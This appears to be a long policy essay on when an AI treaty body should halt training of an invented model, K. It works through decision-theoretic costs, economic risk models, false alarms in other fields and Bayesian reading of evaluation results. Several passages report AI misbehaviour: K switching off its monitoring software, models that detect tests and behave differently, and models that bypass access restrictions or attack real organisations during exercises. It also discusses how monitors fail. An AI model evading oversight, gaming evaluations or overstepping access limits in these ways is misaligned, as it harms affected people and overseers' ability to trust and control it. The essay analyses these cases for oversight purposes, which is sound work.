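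The previous calculations for the invented case treated a halt as a complete remedy that costs 1. Suppose instead that halting for one period costs 1 and only buys time. Keeping training halted in the second period costs another 50, because it means giving up K and its successors for good. Losing control still costs 100, and the danger is still 40%.

| Plan | Cost if K is dangerous (40%) | Cost if K is safe (60%) | Expected cost |
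|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Stop for good | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Halt for one period, learn nothing, then resume | 101 | 1 | 41 |
| Halt for one period, learn whether K is dangerous, then decide | 51 | 1 | 21 |

If the body had to choose once and for all, it should let training continue, since continuing costs 40 and halting costs 51. If it can halt first and find out about K before choosing again, halting costs 21. The information is worth 20, the difference between the last two rows. The body couldn't get the same benefit by learning about K while training continued, because it might find out that K was dangerous too late to stop.

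The halt is better than continuing if it has more than a 5% chance of settling the question. But a halt that yields no information is slightly worse than continuing, so a treaty that stops training without funding research into the halted model loses most of the benefit.

Opponents of a halt can use the same reasoning, because a halt may also be hard to reverse. Patients may die waiting for a treatment it delays, and the halt itself may become permanent. In the example, if a halt on a safe K had a 20% chance of becoming permanent, its expected cost would rise from 21 to 27. Continuing would become the better choice only if that chance exceeded 63%.

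Some evidence may come only from further training, so a halt could prevent researchers from getting it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. That would favor halting K's training, since K already exists and researchers could test it during the halt, though they could not test its successors.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have tried to weigh the benefits of AI against the risk with more realistic numbers. In the first of two models, Jones supposes that each extra year of running a powerful AI raises consumption by 10% but carries some risk of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, and a year's consumption is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk only if

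annual risk × 6 < 10%,

which means an annual risk below about 1.7%. This is an action threshold for a one-year halt, and it is not far from the 1% in the invented case, even though he arrived at it from a different direction.

How long the AI should run depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under one standard assumption, "log utility", each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, which has no upper limit. At an annual risk of 1%, society should then run the AI for 40 years, accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and become 55 times richer if it survives. Under another standard assumption, well-being approaches a ceiling, and a parameter, γ, measures how sharply the value of extra consumption falls. With γ = 2 and the same 1% risk, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.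 At an annual risk of 2%, society shouldn't start at all under either assumption. Jones says that both risk figures are made up.

The second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. It also allows AI to reduce ordinary death rates, or to cause a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the highest extinction risk that would be worth accepting.

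| How sharply extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rates halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gently (γ = 1.01, close to log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Sharply (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| More sharply (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth makes little difference in the lower two rows, because people already close to the ceiling on well-being have little to gain. Halving death rates makes a great difference, because it gives people more years of life, which is also what extinction would take from them. The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mainly on medicine, unless one believes that well-being has no ceiling.

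A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to later years, can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. For a singularity at γ = 2, Jones finds that it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce death rates. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would also live longer.

A 40% risk would be acceptable in only three of the table's twelve cells, all in the top row. But the comparison with K is loose, because K's 40% is the chance of losing control, which might not kill everyone. More importantly, the table compares adopting AI with never adopting it. The body is deciding whether to halt training temporarily, which gives up much less than a permanent halt. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while researchers make AI safer, but his model leaves out that option. Houlden (2024) extended *The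 AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing for safety work and some economic growth without AI, and these changes weakened the case for accepting high risks.

### How much safety is worth buying

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000.

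His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, even if future generations are not counted. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, no spending would be worthwhile. In the terms of the invented case, the result depends on p and e as much as on L.

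The same figures can be used to interpret the invented 1-to-100 ratio. A life worth $10 million is worth about 118 years of output per head. If losing control would kill everyone, a halt that costs a hundredth as much costs a little over a year of national output. That would be extraordinarily high for a short pause in training if growth stayed at 2% either way, but not if the halt delayed 10% growth by a year and took 7% off every later income.

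Suppose that losing control would kill one person in a hundred. L would then be about 1.2 years of output. A halt that cost a tenth of a year's output would be justified only if the danger were above 8.5%, assuming the halt was sure to work. K, at 40%, would still be well over that threshold, but many models would not be.

These figures are much less reliable for large risks, because officials derive the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small ones. Multiplying that value by K's 40% gives $4 million a person, which hardly anyone could pay.

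### Counting future people, or only those alive now

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom compared the cost of delaying space settlement with the cost of extinction. He estimated that humanity loses the potential for at least a hundred trillion lives for every second it delays settling the nearby galaxies. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any likely delay is tiny by comparison, whereas extinction would lose everything. By his estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

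The result comes almost entirely from giving possible future people the same weight as people who already exist. If K's 40% were a risk of extinction, removing it would justify a delay of more than 400 million years, which no parliament would consider. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that such arguments demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so democratic governments can't base policy on them. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

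The 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone instead is x, launching it now beats never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If it would extend life to only 60 years, the limit falls to 33%, and K would fail. The 97% depends on enormous gains in lifespan and on a choice between now and never.

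Bostrom's advice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* changes when he allows for waiting. In this model, the risk of disaster falls by some fraction each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying at a rate of 2.5% a year. At a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and 3.9 years if it halves the risk each year. If the risk never falls, the best choice is to launch at once, unless people also discount future years at 3%, in which case it is never to launch.

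The same formula applies to the invented case if K's 40% is the chance that launching K's successors would kill everyone. If research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is 7.3 years. Some delay is worthwhile as long as research cuts the risk by at least 3.5% a year, which would take it from 40% to 38.6% in the first year. So on assumptions that strongly favor speed and give no weight to future generations, a halt is still worthwhile if safety research makes even slow progress.

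The model also exaggerates the cost of a short delay. It spreads 40 years of remaining life evenly, which gives a death rate of 2.5% a year, but most people alive are fairly young and won't die soon. The 170,000 deaths a day are about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, a halt would be worthwhile even if research cut the risk by only about 1% a year.

Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers such as nuclear war that a safe superintelligence might reduce. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the danger of launching AGI. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, though a few percent is still far below 40%.

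The LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* focused on the paper's choice to count only the length and quality of existing people's lives. One critic objected that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another asked why the paper treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side case, when it could also save people who are dying now. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies and doesn't endorse that view all things considered. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

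In the end he favors moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing briefly before full use. That is closer to the conditional treaty than you would expect from his 97% figure, although he would probably want a later and shorter halt than many of the treaty's supporters would.

### False alarms and missed warnings in other fields

No treaty body has declared that loss of control over AI is imminent, so the only record of comparable decisions comes from other fields. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested the frequent claim by critics of precaution that history is full of expensive false alarms, in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms leading to needless regulation, and checked what had happened in each.

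Only four of the alleged false alarms held up as false: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the regulation of the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a maize disease in the American South. Most of the others were real risks, cases that scientists hadn't settled, or alarms that had never led to regulation. A false alarm can injure people as well as waste money. In the swine flu campaign, the government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against a pandemic that never came, and some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

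Four in 88 is not the general rate of false alarms, because Hansen and Tickner started from critics' lists, which leave out warnings that everyone accepts and false alarms that nobody noticed. They also had to use judgment in classifying the cases, and they published the results through an agency that favors precaution. Still, the chapter gives treaty drafters a good reason to check any list of past false alarms before using it to argue for a high standard of proof.

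Tornado forecasting gives better data on whether false alarms damage trust. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different proportions of false alarms, holding other factors constant. Where the proportion was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. The pattern held when false alarms were measured over different areas and periods.

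The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent.

Survey evidence is less clear. *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports a survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, who overestimated how accurate warnings are. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say that they took shelter. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do during a warning, so the casualty figures probably deserve more weight. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a siren, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that their analysis missed.

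If the effect is real, a false alarm today makes a disaster more likely later. Suppose a needless halt of K would make governments 20 percentage points less likely to obey the next declaration, and there is a 10% chance of a real danger that would call for one. With L at 100, the expected loss from reduced trust is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, twice the loss from the halt itself. Adding it to H triples the action threshold, from 1% to 3%, but doesn't change the decision about K.

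Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size, so the Weather Service could not have reduced casualties by trading one kind of error for the other, for example by issuing fewer warnings. Better forecasts did save lives, because they lowered the national proportion of false alarms over the period, which cut deaths by between 4% and 11%.

The World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency, much as the deciding body would declare imminent loss of control, and within five years it faced complaints about both a false alarm and a missed warning. It declared an emergency over a new strain of influenza in April 2009 and a pandemic that June. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and several governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe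 accused the organisation and governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Many people still remember the pandemic as a false alarm, although researchers later estimated that the virus had killed more than 280,000 people in its first year, compared with about 18,500 deaths confirmed by laboratories.

In March 2014 Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola. Doctors Without Borders, a medical charity, warned in June that the epidemic was out of control, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare an emergency until August 8, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. The WHO's own panel of outside experts found no justification for the delay. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, officials had worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

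The criticism of 2009 may have made officials more hesitant in 2014, although budget cuts and weak local health services also slowed the response. The organisation applied the same rules in both years, and those rules define an emergency in words without setting a probability threshold. A body that used similar rules to decide whether loss of control over AI was imminent would be open to the same pressures, and probably stronger ones, because its members would include the governments whose companies it had to stop.

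Mistaken warnings about AI are harder to learn from than mistaken warnings about tornadoes or pandemics. A tornado warning has no effect on the weather, so forecasters know within hours whether they were right. Health officials in 1976 could also see that the pandemic hadn't come, and vaccinating Americans couldn't explain its absence in other countries. A halt to AI removes what would have shown whether the danger was real, so a halt that prevented a disaster can look the same as a false alarm.

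Something similar happened with the "Y2K bug", a fault that threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, few systems failed, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were necessary. Skeptics could at least point to countries that had spent much less and also had few failures. The same comparison for K would require a state outside the treaty to train a similar model, which nobody should want.

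Successful halts can therefore damage the body's credibility as much as false alarms do, and the cost of 2 in the example may apply to both. The body can reduce this cost by publishing, with its declaration, what it expects researchers to find inside K if the danger is real. If they study K after the halt and don't find it, the body will have some evidence that it was wrong.

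## Judging how much evaluation results prove

When K repeatedly tried to switch off its monitoring software, the body raised its estimated probability of danger from 10% to 40%. This increased the odds sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so the body must have thought that a dangerous model was six times as likely as a harmless one to behave as K did.

Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. If it were 2 instead of 6, K's behavior would have raised the estimate only to 18%, and if it were 20, to 69%. A developer in this invented case who wanted to dispute the 40% estimate would therefore do well to question the ratio first.

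### An evaluation as a diagnostic test

Evaluating a model is a lot like screening a patient for a disease, and doctors judge a screening test by two rates. Applied to AI, a test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless models that it flags. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For a clean result, it is the share of dangerous models that the test misses divided by the share of harmless models that it passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then fits on one line:

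odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The body would suspect most models less than it suspected K. Suppose another developer in the invented case is training a second model, J, and the body puts the chance that J is dangerous at 2% before the audit. The audit has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The table shows the expected audit results for 1,000 models like J.

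| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Clean | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

If the audit flags J, the probability that J is dangerous is 16 in 114, or 14%. This is much lower than the audit's sensitivity of 80%, with which it is easily confused, because harmless models are so much more common that they make up most of the flagged ones. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls to 4 in 886, or 0.45%.

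J's 2% probability is already above the 1% action threshold from the invented costs, so the audit is useful only if it can clear J, which a clean result does. But if the audit's sensitivity were 40%, it would miss 12 of the 20 dangerous models, and a clean result would leave a probability of 12 in 894, or 1.3%. J's training would have to halt even though the auditors had found nothing wrong. For a clean result to clear J, the audit needs a sensitivity of at least about 56%.

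False positives accumulate when the institutes test every model above the compute threshold. With 20 harmless models a year and a false-positive rate of 10%, they should expect to flag two a year, with an 88% chance of flagging at least one. If 2% of the models are dangerous, the same audits would catch a dangerous one about once every three years, so the body would see about six false positives for each true one. At a 1% threshold, each of those false positives would lead to a false alarm. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would cut false positives to one every five years. A flagged J would then have a 62% chance of being dangerous, provided that the stricter audit still caught 80% of dangerous models.

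### Tests of capability and tests of behavior

Righetti points out that a failed capability test proves more than a passed one. Suppose 98% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones pass. A pass then raises the probability that J is dangerous from 2% to only 3.8%, while a fail lowers it to 0.08%.

Behavioral tests, which examine what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave, tend to provide stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Harmless models rarely sabotage the people overseeing them, but a dangerous model may behave well during the test. If a test flags 40% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones, a bad result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to 45%, while a clean result lowers it only to 1.2%.

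A body that wants to clear a model should therefore look for a capability that the model lacks and would need to escape control, while a body that wants to justify a halt should look for bad behavior. If the tests show that the model has the capabilities it would need, the body can clear it only on clean behavioral results, which are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence.

### What evaluators can vouch for

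The rates in these examples are invented, and evaluators cannot easily replace them with real ones. Researchers measure a medical test's sensitivity by trying it on patients who are known to be ill, but nobody has a collection of models known to be heading for loss of control.

Researchers have begun to grade the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered the whole of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

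Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall and gave six of the eight properties the same grade. They graded the evidence on autonomous replication only "speculative" because the two available studies had opposing results. None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would hold in the real world. They think responsible researchers may never be able to run a high-scoring study of the most dangerous properties, since it would mean letting a dangerous model loose.

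"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so the treaty body couldn't convert it into a value for p. The grades also depend on how strictly the raters score. Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances) was graded "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring "weakly plausible". The studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so a treaty body that waited for a review like this one would be relying on evidence about older models to judge newer ones.

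Evaluators acknowledge these limits. Scholefield and colleagues noted that people in the field consider evaluation an immature science, or even an "art", and that nobody knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that such loopholes are now a leading concern among people who design evaluations. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with the pace of development and rapidly rising compute costs.

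The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. In 2026, it found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. AISI called this encouraging but not enough to conclude that models would never undermine safety work in real conditions. It had tested only a limited number of scenarios, and it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

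### Models that suspect a test

By the end of 2026 that second reservation had become much more serious. When the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The figure appears in a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

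A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that thought, just as an honest employee may notice a security camera and carry on as before. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a dangerous model would behave better because it suspected a test. Suppose a dangerous model recognised J's audit half the time and behaved well whenever it did. The audit's sensitivity would fall from 80% to 40%, and a clean result would no longer clear J.

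If the dangerous model recognized the audit 96% of the time, the sensitivity would be about 3%. The audit would then flag a smaller share of dangerous models than of harmless ones, and a clean result would slightly raise the probability that J is dangerous, from 2% to 2.1%. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the model changes its behavior whenever it suspects an audit. But it shows that a clean result can be worthless even if nobody makes a mistake in the audit.

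Developers have published little that would help the body judge how far it is from this worst case. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity, it found that awareness of being tested had apparently shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because the body could use such an estimate to correct the sensitivity but can't do so with a count of apparently affected transcripts.

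Models may also be most likely to suspect a test in the scenarios where the body most needs a reliable answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests, and that the rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with a high degree of autonomy. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of being tested, so a fall in the measured rate would not necessarily mean that models were recognizing tests less often.

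A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a bad result much less than a good one. The body should be wary if K's developer argues that K thought the audit was a simulation and would never have attacked real monitoring software. An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows why. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

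Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for believing so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. K's developer could still argue for a somewhat lower likelihood ratio, but the claim that K thought it was only being tested is not a reason to ignore what K did.

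### A clean record in n trials

A developer may answer doubts about one clean audit by offering thousands of clean trials. If a model misbehaves in a fraction r of trials, the chance that it never misbehaves in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after n trials with no failures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

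| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 43 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

Even if all 43 of the institute's runs with Mythos 5 had shown no misbehavior, the results would still have been compatible with a misbehavior rate of one in 15. Even with a failure rate limit of 0.3%, a model that carried out a million tasks a day could fail 3,000 times a day.

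The rule also depends on conditions that AI trials seldom meet. The trials must be independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not, since whatever makes the model behave well in one run probably makes it behave well in the others. The trials must resemble real use. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, more trials of the same kind add almost no evidence. Evaluators must also notice the failures, and if they catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

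That last condition is the easiest to check. When UK AISI built an automatic monitor to catch models cheating in its evaluations, it estimated how many cases the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had found by hand. It therefore presents its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

Even a perfect count of K's failures would not give the body p. The failure rate measures how often K misbehaves in a trial, while p is the probability that continued training will take K or its successors past the point of no return. A model could misbehave often without doing harm, or misbehave only once but at a critical moment.

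### Real incidents

A real-world incident avoids the main weakness of a laboratory test, which is that the behavior might not occur outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

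These cases are good evidence that Claude sometimes works around restrictions, but poor evidence that loss of control is imminent. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often harmless models do the same, and a model can be over-eager to finish its task without being close to escaping human control. Suppose 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would produce incidents like these in a year of heavy use. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and the probability of danger from J would rise only from 2% to 3%.

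The institute's July incident was more serious, since Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they relied on. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models when they recreated the exercise. The body can't use behavior that most leading models share to decide which of them to halt. The behavior might still be a reason to think that all of them are more dangerous than the body had assumed, in which case the body should raise its starting figure for every model.

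The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth in a batch of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

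Applying the 3/n rule to all 481 million transcripts would be a mistake. Most of them probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything, and all four incidents came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, which makes them closer to one observation than four. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the search, so any blind spot it has about its own conduct would affect the results. Even so, a developer that searches this widely and publishes what it finds gives the body much better evidence than one that reports no incidents because it hasn't looked. The treaty shouldn't treat the second developer's lack of reported incidents as evidence that it is safer.

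### Monitoring

Monitoring is a middle option between testing and waiting for incidents. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. They can do this every day, during training and internal use, so the evidence doesn't depend on a few staged scenarios.

How much a month without alerts proves depends on the monitor's sensitivity. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute found that many of the properties that let people monitor a model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A month without alerts may therefore prove less about next year's model than it did about last year's, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

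The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should rest less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live data and incident handling. That is sensible for a product regulator, but the deciding body may have to judge K during training, before the public has used it. The live data would then be records of the developer's own use of K, and the developer holds those records.

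Outsiders can't make up for this by relying on public information. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) asked specialists in open-source intelligence, which draws on such information, whether they could detect loss of control. Public information has already revealed many precursor behaviors in real use, but it cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence. So the treaty needs to give the institutes access to the developer's monitoring records and some way to test the monitor with planted examples.

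Evidence of different kinds can add up quickly. If J's audit and its monitoring both flag J, and each result has a likelihood ratio of 8, the probability of danger rises from 2% to 14% after the first and to 57% after the second. This calculation is right only if the two results are independent. If both flagged J because of the same event, the body has one piece of evidence, and the probability is still 14%.

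### Forecasts and the starting figure

All of these calculations begin with a prior, the probability estimated before the audit, which is 2% for J and 10% for K. No AI system has yet caused a loss of control from which people couldn't recover, so the body can't get the prior from past frequencies and would have to rely largely on expert forecasts.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of existential risk from AI are little more than guesses. They see three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and a count of smaller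 impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, and experts' judgments differ widely.

Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave between 0.25% and 12%. Among "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting other events, the median was 0.38%, and three-quarters gave 1% or less.

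Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to believe. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one who reports it and one who never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first would score better. Someone who habitually exaggerates small risks can therefore look as skilled as someone who doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters do exaggerate the risk from AI, partly because people who are worried about it are more likely to take up forecasting it.

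They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such numbers, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They think a state must give its citizens a justification before limiting their freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction.

A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as they also claim, that restrictions would increase the risk. The reader thought a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, and it applies to the body's decision too. A body that refuses to name a probability and lets K's training continue is still acting as if the danger were below the threshold.

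Another reply, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability for a unique event. They largely agree, but they object that these particular forecasts lack justification, and they accept that this could change.

The body's question is also narrower than the tournament's, because it concerns one model over 18 months, on the condition that training continues. The body also has test results to inform its answer. One reader of the essay complained that forecasts of AI risk never make clear what people are assumed to be doing about the danger in the meantime. The proposition about K largely avoids this problem by specifying what happens to K's training.

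But none of these replies produces a reliable prior, and the thought experiment about the two forecasters is a particular problem for a treaty with a 1% threshold. One percent is the lowest answer the second forecaster gives, so the body couldn't tell from anyone's record whether "1%" meant 1% or one in a million. The objection is much weaker against an estimate like 40%, since forecasters who give such figures for everyday events soon find out whether they are accurate.

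### How far the starting figure changes the decision

The body can at least check whether the disagreement matters in a given case by repeating the calculation for a range of priors. The table shows the results for J, using some of the tournament's figures. Those figures are only a rough guide, because extinction by 2100 is a different event from losing control of J or its successors within 18 months.

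| Prior | Where it comes from | If the audit flags J | If J is clean (sensitivity 80%) | If J is clean (sensitivity 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Invented | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters' median | 3.0% | 0.08% | 0.25% |
| 2% | The body's figure for J | 14% | 0.45% | 1.3% |
| 3% | AI experts' median | 20% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 12% | Top quarter of AI experts begins here | 52% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

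The figures for a flagged J assume a sensitivity of 80%. With a 1% threshold, the audit can then change the decision only for people whose prior is between about 0.13% and 4.3%. Someone who starts at 0.1% would let J's training continue even if the audit flagged it, and someone who starts at 12% would halt it even if the audit found nothing. If the sensitivity is 40%, the range narrows to 0.25% to 1.5%. Better tests would therefore settle more of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists than further argument about the prior would.

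The prior matters less for K, because both priors lead to a probability above the 1% threshold. K's behavior had a likelihood ratio of 6, so a body that started from the superforecasters' 0.38% would end at 2.2%, and one that started from the AI experts' 3% would end at 16%. If the body used the lower prior, K's developer could avoid a halt by persuading it that the likelihood ratio was below about 2.6, for example by showing that harmless models often interfere with monitoring software by accident. Under a preponderance standard, the body could declare only if its prior was above 14%, which is higher than most of the experts in the tournament would estimate.

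## Choosing between a precautionary and a more-likely-than-not standard

At a probability of 40%, K's training would continue under a more-likely-than-not standard. It would probably stop under a precautionary standard, but people use "precautionary" for several different rules, some of which would allow the training to continue.

### What "precautionary" can mean

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars them from using a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes Vanuatu's ambassador, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when arguing for small island states in the climate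 negotiations of 1991.

Under Principle 15, K's developer couldn't defend further training merely by pointing out that nobody is certain K is dangerous. But the principle sets no probability, 40% or otherwise, at which the deciding body must halt training. A preponderance standard requires much less than full certainty, so a treaty could adopt one and still comply with Principle 15.

Other versions give governments permission to act on uncertain evidence. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization has ruled, for example, that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. Such permission protects a government from legal challenge if it acts, but does not require it to act. Under a rule of this kind, the body deciding about K's training could lawfully halt it or let it continue.

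The most demanding versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drew up in 1998, places it on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) provides that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Druzin and colleagues would apply this reasoning to AI and keep products off the market until people fully understand their potential effects, including any threat to human existence. Nobody fully understands today's models, so a literal application would ban them. A milder application, requiring proof only that safety is more likely than not, would let K's training continue.

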